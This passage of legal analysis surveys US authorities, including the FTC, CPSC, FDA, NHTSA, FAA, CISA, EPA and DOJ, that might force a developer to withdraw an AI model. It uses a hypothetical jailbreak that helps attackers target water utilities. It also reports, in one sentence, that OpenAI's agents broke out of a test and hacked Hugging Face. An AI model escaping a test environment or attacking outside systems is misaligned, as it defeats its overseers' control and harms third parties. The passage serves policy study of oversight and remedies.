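The FTC continued some of its work on AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In April 2026 Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would pursue deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

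Three months later the agency proposed a broad theory of deception. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. An executive order had directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to truthful output. The law firm Steptoe points out that the theory extends deception from what companies say about their products to how they design them.

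On its face, this gives the FTC a way to object to a model itself, but it does not help much with a jailbreak. The proposal concerns deliberate steering. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), it exempts "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce by mistake, because they result from technical limits, not design decisions. A jailbreak is also a failure the developer did not intend, and the person who uses one gets the output he asked for, so it does not mislead him.

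The mood changed again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. On 25 September Ferguson said at a Reuters event that existing law made companies responsible for what their agents do. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Five days later, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year.

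On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under state law over ChatGPT's safety. By early December the FTC had announced no lawsuit against either company.

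These steps show that the FTC will now investigate a leading developer, which looked unlikely a year earlier, but not that it has abandoned its reasoning about Rytr. In the incidents under investigation, companies' own agents did the damage, so the FTC can blame the companies without relying on misuse by anyone else. In the running case, however, a user would have to tell the model to attack. Ferguson's remark about tools might help the developer in that case, since it puts responsibility on whoever gives the instruction.

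### The unfairness test in the running case

The FTC's lawyers would first have to decide which practice to call unfair, a choice that affects every part of the unfairness test. They could choose "serving the model", which matches the order they want, or "serving the model with a known and unrepaired jailbreak", which is easier to prove unfair.

**Substantial injury.** An attack that contaminated or cut off a city's water would plainly cause substantial injury, even if most victims had never used the model. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court in California upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who were not the website's customers. The company had not written the false cheques, but it had built and run the system that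 made them possible.

*Neovi* is the officials' best precedent because the defendant supplied a tool that other people misused. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) also helps, because the appeals court held that a hotel company whose guests' card details were stolen by hackers could be liable for foreseeable harm, even though the hackers caused it more directly. Bullock and colleagues relied on the same principle when they suggested that Section 5 could reach an AI lab whose product criminals foreseeably misuse.

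But in both cases the injury had already happened many times. Here nobody has been injured yet, so the case depends on whether injury is "likely". The FTC argued in the LabMD case that a practice could be likely to cause injury if the possible harm was large, even when its probability was low. That reading would help the officials here. In 2016 an appeals court considering whether to suspend the LabMD order rejected it, saying that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. The ruling was preliminary and binds no other court, but its reasoning is hard to rebut. Officials who received their evidence on Friday can show that the jailbreak works, but they may not know whether anyone hostile has found it or how many utilities are vulnerable to the attacks.

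The requirement that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury favours the officials. Households cannot choose their water company or inspect its computers, and they would have no warning. The developer could reply that utilities can repair their own systems, but customers cannot make a utility do so quickly.

The definition of the practice matters most when weighing its benefits. If the practice is leaving a known jailbreak unfixed, it benefits almost nobody except the company, which saves the cost of a fix. But the natural remedy would then be an order to fix the jailbreak rather than withdraw the model. If the practice is serving the model at all, the judge has to consider everything that 200 million people do with it.

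Suppose, for illustration, that the service is worth $1 a day to each user, so that a week offline costs users $1.4 billion, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. The week offline is then worth its cost only if it reduces the probability of an attack by at least 14 percentage points. If users can switch to a rival chatbot and lose only 10 cents a day, the threshold falls to 1.4 points. But attackers can switch too, and if the same trick works on the rival model, withdrawing this one achieves very little. No judge would decide the case by this arithmetic, but the lawyers would argue about the same quantities, and the officials have only a weekend's evidence about the most important one, how much withdrawal would reduce the probability of an attack.

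### False safety claims

The officials have an easier case if the company has said something false. Suppose it promises on its website that safeguards prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks. The promise is a representation, it misleads customers if the jailbreak works reliably, and the FTC generally presumes that an express claim is material. Before Friday, the company could say it had believed the promise. That excuse becomes much weaker if the company keeps the wording after officials have demonstrated the jailbreak, although the FTC does not have to prove intent.

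Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could act against developers that break the commitments they made in the White House accord of September 2026, which would give the accord some legal force. The agency would still have to show that breaking a promise about board committees and auditors was likely to mislead consumers, and few consumers will have read that promise.

A deception case is poorly suited to forcing a model's withdrawal, because an order normally has to bear a reasonable relation to the violation, and a company can cure a false claim by retracting it. The developer could quickly delete one sentence from its website and keep serving the model. It could also warn publicly that a known technique defeats its safeguards, which would be honest but might prompt attackers to look for the technique.

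The best argument for an injunction combines the deception and unfairness theories. The company told the public the model was safe, it now has evidence to the contrary, and keeping the model in service unrepaired exposes people to a danger they cannot see or avoid. The false claim makes the company less sympathetic when the judge weighs the harm on each side, and the likely injury gives the judge a reason to stop the service, not just the advertising.

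The developer would answer that the FTC is asking a court to close a lawful service because a criminal might misuse it, which the agency itself called inconsistent with the law when it released Rytr from its order. Judges can read Section 5 differently from the commissioners, and the FTC may change its position if it explains why, but the Rytr decision, made a year earlier, would still be awkward for the agency. The developer could add that nobody has been hurt, that it disputes the evidence, and that millions of people would lose a service they use for work and study.

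The developer would probably also object on First Amendment grounds. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, opposed the FTC's proposed policy on accuracy partly because it argued that judging which AI outputs are acceptable would act as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Like an objection based on *Vullo*, this one is weaker against an order aimed at working attack code than against one that also cuts off every harmless answer the model would have given.

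On these facts, the developer has the stronger argument on whether to order full withdrawal. If a judge believed the officials, the judge could issue a narrower order requiring the company to correct its claims or adopt the partial restrictions that officials could have requested on Friday. Full withdrawal becomes more likely if a joint test confirms the jailbreak, the company cannot fix it quickly, and there are signs that attackers already have it.

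An order to withdraw a model would be easier to draft than an order to make it safe. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant. An order to stop serving a model is clear enough for a company to obey and a judge to enforce.

The commissioners may be easy to persuade. Ferguson helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials that has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). If he agreed on Friday night, the commissioners could vote over the weekend and their lawyers could ask for a temporary restraining order on Monday. A judge might rule on that request within days and on a preliminary injunction within weeks. If the judge granted either, a company that kept the model online would face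 fines for contempt of court, which the judge could raise until it complied. The company could ask an appeals court to suspend the order. It could also repair the jailbreak before the hearing and, like Intuit, tell the judge that there was nothing left to stop.

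## Using product recalls and sector regulators

The FTC needs a judge to take a model offline quickly, but several other agencies can order a dangerous product off the market themselves. A mandatory recall is a regulator's order to stop distributing a product and to repair, replace or take back the units already sold. Customers have no copies of a hosted model to return, so the officials in the running case need only the order to stop distribution.

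The table of authorities in the 2024 survey by Bullock and colleagues omits product recalls and the agencies that regulate medical devices, cars and aircraft. The federal government could not base a licensing system on recall laws, but it might still be able to use one of those laws to order the withdrawal of a single model.

### How the government stops a consumer product

The broadest recall law is the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The Commission has two main powers over products already on sale.

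The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue in federal district court under section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act over an "imminently hazardous consumer product", meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The judge can grant whatever temporary or permanent relief is necessary to protect the public, including a recall.

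Under section 15, the Commission can issue its own order against a "substantial product hazard", which is a defect, or a breach of a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. It can order the company to stop distributing the product, to warn the public, and to repair, replace or refund the product. The company is normally entitled to a formal hearing first, which can take years. The Commission began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over hazardous goods that other sellers had supplied through its warehouses, and ruled against the company in July 2024. During such a case, the Commission can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which lasts up to 30 days and can be extended.

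Officials in a hurry can combine the two powers and skip the hearing:

1. The Commission notifies the manufacturer and determines that the product is imminently hazardous.
2. It files a section 12 lawsuit.
3. It orders the company to cease distribution at once.

The order binds the company without a judge's approval, but the Commission must rescind it if the court later finds that the product is not imminently hazardous. The Commission also does not have to compare the costs of its action with the benefits, so it could avoid much of the argument about what 200 million people lose when a model goes offline. The developer could still raise those losses in court, where the Commission has to show that the risk is "unreasonable".

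The fines for defying a Commission order are small for a large developer. The maximum civil penalty in 2026 is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. For a company with 200 million users, $17.15 million is less than nine cents per user. But the Commission can ask a court to enforce its order, and executives who knowingly and wilfully violate it risk prosecution.

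In principle, the Commission could order the model offline immediately, but it is unclear whether a model is something the Commission regulates.

### Whether a hosted model is an "article"

A consumer product is "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use, consumption or enjoyment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that the Commission's jurisdiction depends largely on this definition. Manufacturers contested it in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979), when the Commission wanted to use section 12 against aluminium wiring systems that it considered a fire hazard in homes. They argued that a wiring system was not a consumer product, and the appeals court agreed with them that section 12 applied only to consumer products.

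Much of the definition fits a chatbot easily. People use chatbots at home, at school and for recreation, and free access makes no difference because the definition covers personal use as well as sales. It is harder to say whether a chatbot is an "article".

In ordinary English an article is a physical thing, but a user of a hosted model only sends text to a server and gets text back. A federal appeals court applied that ordinary meaning in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a dispute over digital models of teeth that a company had transmitted to the United States from Pakistan. The court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and did not include electronically transmitted data. That ruling does not bind a court reading the *Consumer Product Safety Act*, but the Act uses the same word, and its other provisions also suggest physical goods. For instance,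 inspectors may enter factories and warehouses, and a recall notice normally has to include a photograph of the product.

The best reply comes from medical law. The statutory definition of a medical device lists physical things, such as instruments and implants, and ends with any "similar or related article". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless regulates standalone software as a device, and Congress accepted this in 2016 when it exempted certain software functions from the definition. If software can be an article under the medical device definition, the argument goes, it can also be one under the definition of a consumer product. The developer would answer that Congress has addressed software in the medical statute but never in the definition of a consumer product.

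*AI-Relevant Regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI systems are often consumer products and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list their models under "Product" on their websites. This is weak evidence, because banks also call their mortgages products, and mortgages are not the kind of product that the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalls.

Software inside a physical product is a much easier case. In 2014 Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because waving a hand near one could silence it during a fire. The company disabled the feature with a remote update, and owners did not have to return the alarms. CPSC staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute authorized the agency to regulate AI applications "specifically", but that consumer products with AI built into them were within its authority.

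A court would more likely than not hold that a hosted model, offered by itself, is not a consumer product. Officials could argue that the model is a "component part" of the phone or laptop on which people use it, but that would stretch the phrase to make every website a component of every computer. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to decide such questions without deferring to the agency's reading. No court has ruled on this one, however, and the medical comparison gives officials a respectable argument.

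### What Garcia v. Character Technologies decided

The officials might also cite a ruling that a chatbot app can be a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product under product liability law to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas its characters expressed.

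That decision concerned tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Judges developed most of this law and can extend it by analogy. An influential restatement of American tort law defines a product as tangible property, but other things can count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* has no such provision for similar things. The judge did not interpret the Act and had no reason to, because the Commission was not involved.

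The ruling was also an early one from a single trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it. The ruling makes it more likely that a developer will pay for harm its chatbot causes, which gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it gives the Commission no new power.

### The Commission's own position

The Commission would probably not want to test the argument. Three senators had asked how it would protect children from AI-enabled toys. In February 2026, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told them that the agency was neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to Conventus Law.

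Three days later, Feldman (2026) went further in a speech to the toy industry. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, he said that the Commission "is not a content regulator" and that its authority does not cover physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A poisoned water supply would cause physical injury, so the running case passes his first test, but it probably fails the second because the model produces text and somebody else carries out the attack. Officials could argue that producing attack code is part of the model's "operation", but Feldman was plainly trying to narrow the agency's role. He did promise to act decisively on credible risks of physical injury from toys that contain AI.

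Until recently the Commission could barely vote. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in May 2025 and another commissioner resigned that August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*. Before the resignation, the two remaining commissioners had delegated enforcement powers to the acting chairman so that work could continue, according to the National Law Review. A company facing an unprecedented order would certainly have challenged that arrangement. This objection has been much weaker since 8 September 2026, when a third commissioner took office and restored the quorum, as CPSC announced in *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

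The agency remains small. It has requested $135 million for 2027 and would keep its 459 staff positions, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and its allies oppose the request, which is 10 percent below the 2025 budget and comes with a proposal to move the Commission's work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former employees fear the agency is weaker than ever. Feldman disputes this, citing a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, covering 26 million products.

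Both accounts could be true, because recalling dangerous imports takes different skills from judging a disputed jailbreak. In August 2026 the CPSC staff issued a strategy for the agency's own use of AI, which covers import screening, injury data and Microsoft's Copilot assistant but includes no plan for testing a developer's model. The staff would have to borrow experts from elsewhere in government before the Commission could make its finding.

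### Medical devices, vehicles and aircraft

The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and aircraft from its definition of a consumer product. Three other agencies regulate these products, and each has dealt with dangerous software.

**Medical devices.** If the FDA finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm to health or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company gets an informal hearing within 10 days after the order, and the FDA can then extend the order to a recall. The FDA seldom needs to, because companies normally recall their own devices under its supervision.

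In 2024, for example, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app that worked with its insulin pumps. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could stop the insulin. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the company had received 224 reports of injuries. Tandem told users to install a corrected version of the app, and patients kept their pumps.

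**Vehicles.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a manufacturer to notify owners and remedy a safety defect. A defect qualifies if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA announces an initial decision and gives the manufacturer a chance to respond before it makes a final decision and issues the order. The agency has said since 2016 that vehicle software counts as motor vehicle equipment.

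NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles 28 months later, in December 2023. It did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to send a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Autopilot stayed in service throughout. In April 2024 the agency began examining whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

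**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the fastest of these powers. It can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft, when it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. If the agency believes an emergency affecting air safety needs immediate action, it can issue orders without notice.

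On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. In both accidents, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA at first declined to ground the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, after most other countries' regulators had acted. Airlines around the world had 387 of them, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

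Regulators reacted faster in November 2025 to a fault that had killed nobody. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight controls of about 6,000 aircraft in its A320 family. European and American regulators required a fix before further flights, which for most of the aircraft meant reverting to an earlier version of the software. Airlines finished nearly all the work over one weekend. A developer can often do the same with a hosted model by switching users to an older version while engineers repair the new one.

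This last case is the closest American practice comes to what the officials want, which is a binding order that takes software out of use within days because of a danger that has not yet killed anyone. The FAA could issue the order because airlines need its approval to fly any aircraft, and because its engineers already knew the design in detail. A chatbot needs no such approval, and no federal agency's engineers know its design that well.

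### One model in three places

Each regulator's authority depends on what a product is for or what it is part of. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which it judges from how the company labels, advertises and designs the product. A chatbot does not become a medical device merely because some people ask it about a rash. NHTSA covers vehicles and their equipment, and the FAA covers aircraft and their parts.

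Suppose the developer in the running case supplies the same model to three services: a medical company's tool that reads chest scans, a carmaker's voice assistant, and the developer's own public chatbot. All three send their requests to the same servers.

| Where people use the model | Who could act | What that agency could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reads chest scans | FDA | Distribution and clinical use of the tool | The car assistant and the chatbot |
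| Voice assistant in a car | NHTSA | Nothing directly, but it could require the carmaker to remedy a safety defect, for example by disabling the assistant | The scan tool and the chatbot |
| Public chatbot | No sector regulator | Nothing | All three services |

An order would usually go to the maker of the regulated product, here the medical company or the carmaker. Either could comply by switching to a competitor's model. The developer would lose a customer but could still offer its model to the public.

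The finding must also concern a fault in the product the agency regulates. The FDA has a case against the scan tool if the model misses tumours, and NHTSA has one against the assistant if it distracts drivers or interferes with the brakes. The jailbreak in the running case helps an attacker break into a water utility. It doesn't make the scan tool worse at reading scans or the car more likely to crash, so the FDA could not honestly base a finding on Friday's evidence.

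An order from a sector regulator is unlikely to affect many users beyond those it targets. A narrow order can have a much wider effect when a developer cannot tell which users it covers, as happened in June 2026, but a developer knows which businesses it supplies because it has contracts with them and issues each its own access credentials. It could cut off the medical company in minutes without affecting its other customers.

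### Federal computers and the public market

Officials worried about cyberattacks would naturally turn to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA can issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat endangers federal information systems. These directives can require action within hours. On the night of Sunday 13 December 2020, after hackers had compromised the network-management software SolarWinds Orion, CISA told agencies to disconnect affected copies immediately and report back by noon on Monday.

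CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies manage their own systems, and private companies may ignore a directive, although many treat one as a serious warning. So CISA could have the model removed from most civilian government computers over the weekend, but all 200 million public users would still have access. Congress is considering a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems.

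A product can stay on the public market for years after the government orders it off federal computers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because it feared the software could give the Russian government access to their systems. Kaspersky kept selling to American consumers until the Commerce Department banned those sales in June 2024, under rules on technology from foreign adversaries that do not cover an ordinary American developer.

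### Whether several orders add up to a withdrawal

Someone might still argue that the government could use several agencies to pressure a developer into withdrawing a model. CISA would remove the model from federal offices, the FDA from hospitals and NHTSA from cars, while the Commission acted against toys that contain it. Each order would be lawful, and together they might leave the developer with too little business to keep offering the model.

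This kind of pressure could work on some companies. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals might lose most of its revenue from one FDA order. Even a larger developer would face worried business customers, questions from investors and new lawsuits, and might decide that going offline for a week would cost less. If all its services shared a defect, it might also fix them all at once to satisfy the strictest regulator. Tesla, for example, disputed the finding that led to its recall but carried out the recall anyway.

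The argument fails, though, because the regulated sectors together still leave out people who use a chatbot to write letters, plan holidays or debug code. If the model in the running case were in 3 million cars and 300 hospitals, orders covering all of them would not change the legality of the direct service to 200 million people. An attacker would use that service, which does not check users' occupations.

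A coordinated campaign is also legally vulnerable because each agency must act for reasons its own statute recognizes, and the real reason here would be concern about water utilities. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. A developer that received four orders in one weekend, from agencies that had never mentioned its model before, would cite that case and request the agencies' emails to each other to show that their stated reasons were contrived too.

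Sector orders make more sense when the danger comes from a model's use in one sector. If a model gives fatal advice inside an insulin pump, stopping the pump's software removes most of the danger without interrupting service for other users. The officials face a danger that comes from general access to the model, so sector orders are less suitable.

### The running case and the water regulator

The officials can quickly get one useful order from CISA, which can direct civilian agencies on Friday night to stop using the model if the evidence suggests a threat to their systems. CISA can also help find the utilities most at risk, because Congress has let it subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable internet-connected equipment. The FDA, NHTSA and the FAA can do nothing about this jailbreak.

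The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the only recall agency that could argue its authority covers the developer's public service. If Feldman changed his mind, the three commissioners could vote over the weekend, notify the developer, and on Monday both file a section 12 lawsuit and order the company to stop distribution. This would be faster than the FTC's route.

But the developer has already refused once, and it would probably refuse again and ask the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a hosted model is not an "article". It could support that argument with the Commission's own staff report and its acting chairman's speech. It could also repeat the objections it would make to an FTC case. A judge who accepted the "article" argument would dismiss the case without considering those objections, and the order would end with the lawsuit. The ruling would also make the Commission's next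 case harder to win.

A less obvious candidate is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act gives it emergency powers, which Congress extended to terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. The EPA can act on information about a "threatened or potential terrorist attack", or another intentional act designed to disrupt safe drinking water, that may present an imminent and substantial danger to health, if state and local authorities have not acted. The EPA's administrator may then take "such actions as he may deem necessary", including issuing orders and going to court.

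Unlike the recall laws, the emergency provision of the Safe Drinking Water Act addresses the relevant danger, a threat to drinking water. It isn't limited to listed products, so it doesn't matter whether a model counts as an "article", and the EPA can act before an attack happens. In *Trinity American Corp. v. EPA* (1998), an appeals court upheld an order against a foam manufacturer over polluted groundwater and held that the agency did not have to prove that anyone was drinking contaminated water. The penalty for defying an order is up to $15,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. That amount is trivial for this developer, but the EPA could also ask a judge for an injunction, enforceable through contempt.

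The developer would have two good answers. The first is that the EPA needs information about a potential attack, and a jailbreak only gives people a capability. The statute also requires evidence that somebody means to use it. The second is that general words in an emergency statute do not authorize everything. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relied on a similarly open-ended power to stop landlords evicting tenants. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court read that power in light of the examples Congress had listed beside it, such as fumigation and pest control, and let evictions resume. The examples in section 1431 include supplying alternative water, which is very different from closing a chatbot used by 200 million people.

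The EPA's power therefore seems better suited to cases where there is intelligence about a particular plot, and even then the agency would more naturally direct its order to the utilities than to the developer. It could require a threatened utility to disconnect its control systems from the internet or run its pumps by hand until engineers had repaired the systems. Such an order would fit the statute closely and would also protect the water against attackers who used a different model.

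## Asking a court to stop a model: the Justice Department, states and private plaintiffs

If any agency ordered the model offline, the developer would probably challenge the order in court. Officials could instead go to court first. The Justice Department represents the United States in lawsuits and can ask a judge for an injunction without waiting for a regulator to act. It needs a legal basis, and Congress has passed no law that lets it sue over a dangerous AI model as such, but an old Supreme Court decision suggests that it can sometimes sue without such a law.

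### The railway injunction of 1894

In 1894 the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, backed workers in a dispute with the Pullman company by boycotting its sleeping cars. The boycott disrupted rail traffic through Chicago. On 2 July the government asked a federal court for an injunction to protect 22 railroads. According to the union leaders' lawyer, the court issued it the same day without notifying anyone. The court later found that the leaders had disobeyed the injunction and sentenced them to three to six months in jail for contempt.

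The leaders argued that the court had no power to issue the injunction. Justice David Brewer rejected that argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Debs* (1895), holding that the United States had property in the mail the trains carried, which was enough to let it sue. He also reasoned more broadly that a government may ask its own courts for help in carrying out its duties to the public, even when it has no money at stake. Brewer treated the railways as highways. Blocking a highway was a public nuisance, meaning an interference with a right that the whole public shares, and governments had long asked courts to remove nuisances.

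He also said that the government may not take sides in a private dispute and that a court may not forbid an act merely because it is a crime. The act must involve some interference, "actual or threatened", with property or financial rights.

The officials in the running case could use much of this. Threatened interference is enough, so they would not have to wait for an attack. They would also be asking a judge to act rather than relying on the President's word, which avoids the main objection to Truman's steel seizure.

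### What later courts have kept

After *Debs*, courts issued hundreds of injunctions against strikes, until Congress curtailed them in 1932. Congress left open whether the government can sue without a statute in other kinds of case. In *Debs and the Federal Equity Jurisdiction*, Bamzai and Bray (2022) describe two readings of the decision. On the broad one, the United States may sue over any injury to the general welfare. On the narrow one, which they prefer, the government must connect the suit to property, either its own or the kind of public interest that nuisance law protects. They argue that reviving the power to sue without a statute means reviving this limit too, since such a suit has no other boundary.

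Judges have disagreed about those limits. The ruling most favourable to the officials was *United States v. Brand Jewelers, Inc.* (1970), in which Judge Frankel let the government sue a jewellery seller accused of winning judgments against poor customers who had never received the court papers. He held that a burden on interstate commerce did not have to be physical. But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the government's allegations were true.

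But ten years later, in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court rejected the Justice Department's claim that it had implied authority to seek an injunction against a city and its officials for violating residents' constitutional rights. The trial court had already found no authority for the suit in *Debs*. According to the Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases, Judge Aldisert's appeals opinion held that neither Congress's silence nor a lack of adequate remedies was enough to create a right to sue. The department gained the power to sue over police misconduct only when Congress passed a statute in 1994.

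The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in 2021, when the United States sued Texas over its abortion law, but it dismissed the case without an answer. Recent suits have mostly been against governments. In 2024 a trial court let the United States sue to block an Iowa immigration law, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the injunction in January 2025. According to a brief by the ACLU of Iowa (2025), that ruling is no longer precedent because the court vacated it after the government dropped its suit. In August 2025 another judge dismissed the department's suit against Maryland's federal judges, accepting that *Debs* lets the government protect its interests but declining to extend it to a suit against another branch. Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Rejects Trump DOJ Bid To Drop Judges’ Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending in February.

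In the running case, the Justice Department could probably show a property interest, because military bases and federal hospitals depend on local water utilities and an attack could damage federal buildings. The department would have more trouble showing that the developer is doing something wrongful. The government accused Debs and his colleagues of directing the obstruction themselves, but here somebody other than the developer would carry out the attack.

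A judge could find the service a public nuisance under judge-made federal law, but the Supreme Court has kept that law narrow. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), it held that the Clean Air Act displaced federal nuisance claims over power companies' carbon emissions. Officials seeking an order against a model could argue that no comparable statute covers AI models. The developer would reply that Congress already chose the remedies it wanted when it passed laws on hacking and drinking water.

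The developer would also cite *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers, mainly on grounds of press freedom. But Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that courts should not give the President a power that Congress had declined to grant, and that argument would apply to software as well as newspapers. A suit based on *Debs* alone would be unlikely to succeed.

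### Injunctions against fraud and hacking

Congress has authorized injunctions to stop some crimes. Section 1345 of the federal criminal code lets the Attorney General sue to stop anyone who is committing, or is about to commit, certain frauds, including fraud by mail or over the internet. Section 2521 allows similar suits against illegal interception of communications. Judges can act quickly under these laws. Over one weekend in March 2020, the Justice Department sued over a website that offered fake coronavirus vaccine kits, and a judge in Texas ordered the company that had registered the site's web address to block access.

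The department has also used both sections against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In April 2011 it sued thirteen unidentified people who ran the Coreflood botnet, which had infected more than two million computers and stolen banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' control servers with one that sent the malicious software a command to stop running.

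The Coreflood order disabled dangerous software within days, which resembles what the officials want, but the court could issue it only because people were breaking the law and would have continued. Fraud requires an intent to deceive someone out of money or property, and the main hacking offences require knowingly or intentionally breaking into or damaging computers. A company that sells a lawful service and hopes nobody misuses it has neither intent.

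The officials might say that the developer is helping criminals, especially now that it knows about the jailbreak. The Supreme Court has made that argument difficult. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove users they knew supported the group responsible. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected a similar claim against gun makers whose products reached Mexican cartels. Both times the Court looked for active participation in the crime, not just knowledge that some customers were criminals.

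Victims of hacking can sue for an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But the Act expressly bars suits over the negligent design of software, which is close to what a victim would allege about a model with weak safeguards.

These laws work better against the person using the jailbreak. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials and the group's own software to bypass the safeguards on AI models that Microsoft hosted. A federal court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and the models stayed in service. If the officials could identify an attacker, they could seek a similar order, and the developer would probably close that person's account willingly.

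The developer itself might commit fraud if it kept selling subscriptions by promising safeguards it knew were broken. An injunction could then stop those sales, but the company could retract the promise and keep selling subscriptions, as in an FTC deception case.

### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

State laws on business practices and public nuisance are broader than these federal statutes. Plaintiffs used them in three sets of lawsuits in October and November 2026, each of which could end in an order against a developer. (A customer's suit over the June export order had the opposite aim, since it attacked a withdrawal.)

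| Plaintiff and date | Legal basis | Remedy sought | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight state attorneys general, 14 October | State consumer protection laws | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages; some also seek limits on developing self-improving models | Complaints filed in eight state courts |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, 12 November | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to developing or deploying new frontier models | Complaint filed in San Francisco |
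| California's attorney general, 16 November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Changed conduct, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Complaint filed in San Francisco |

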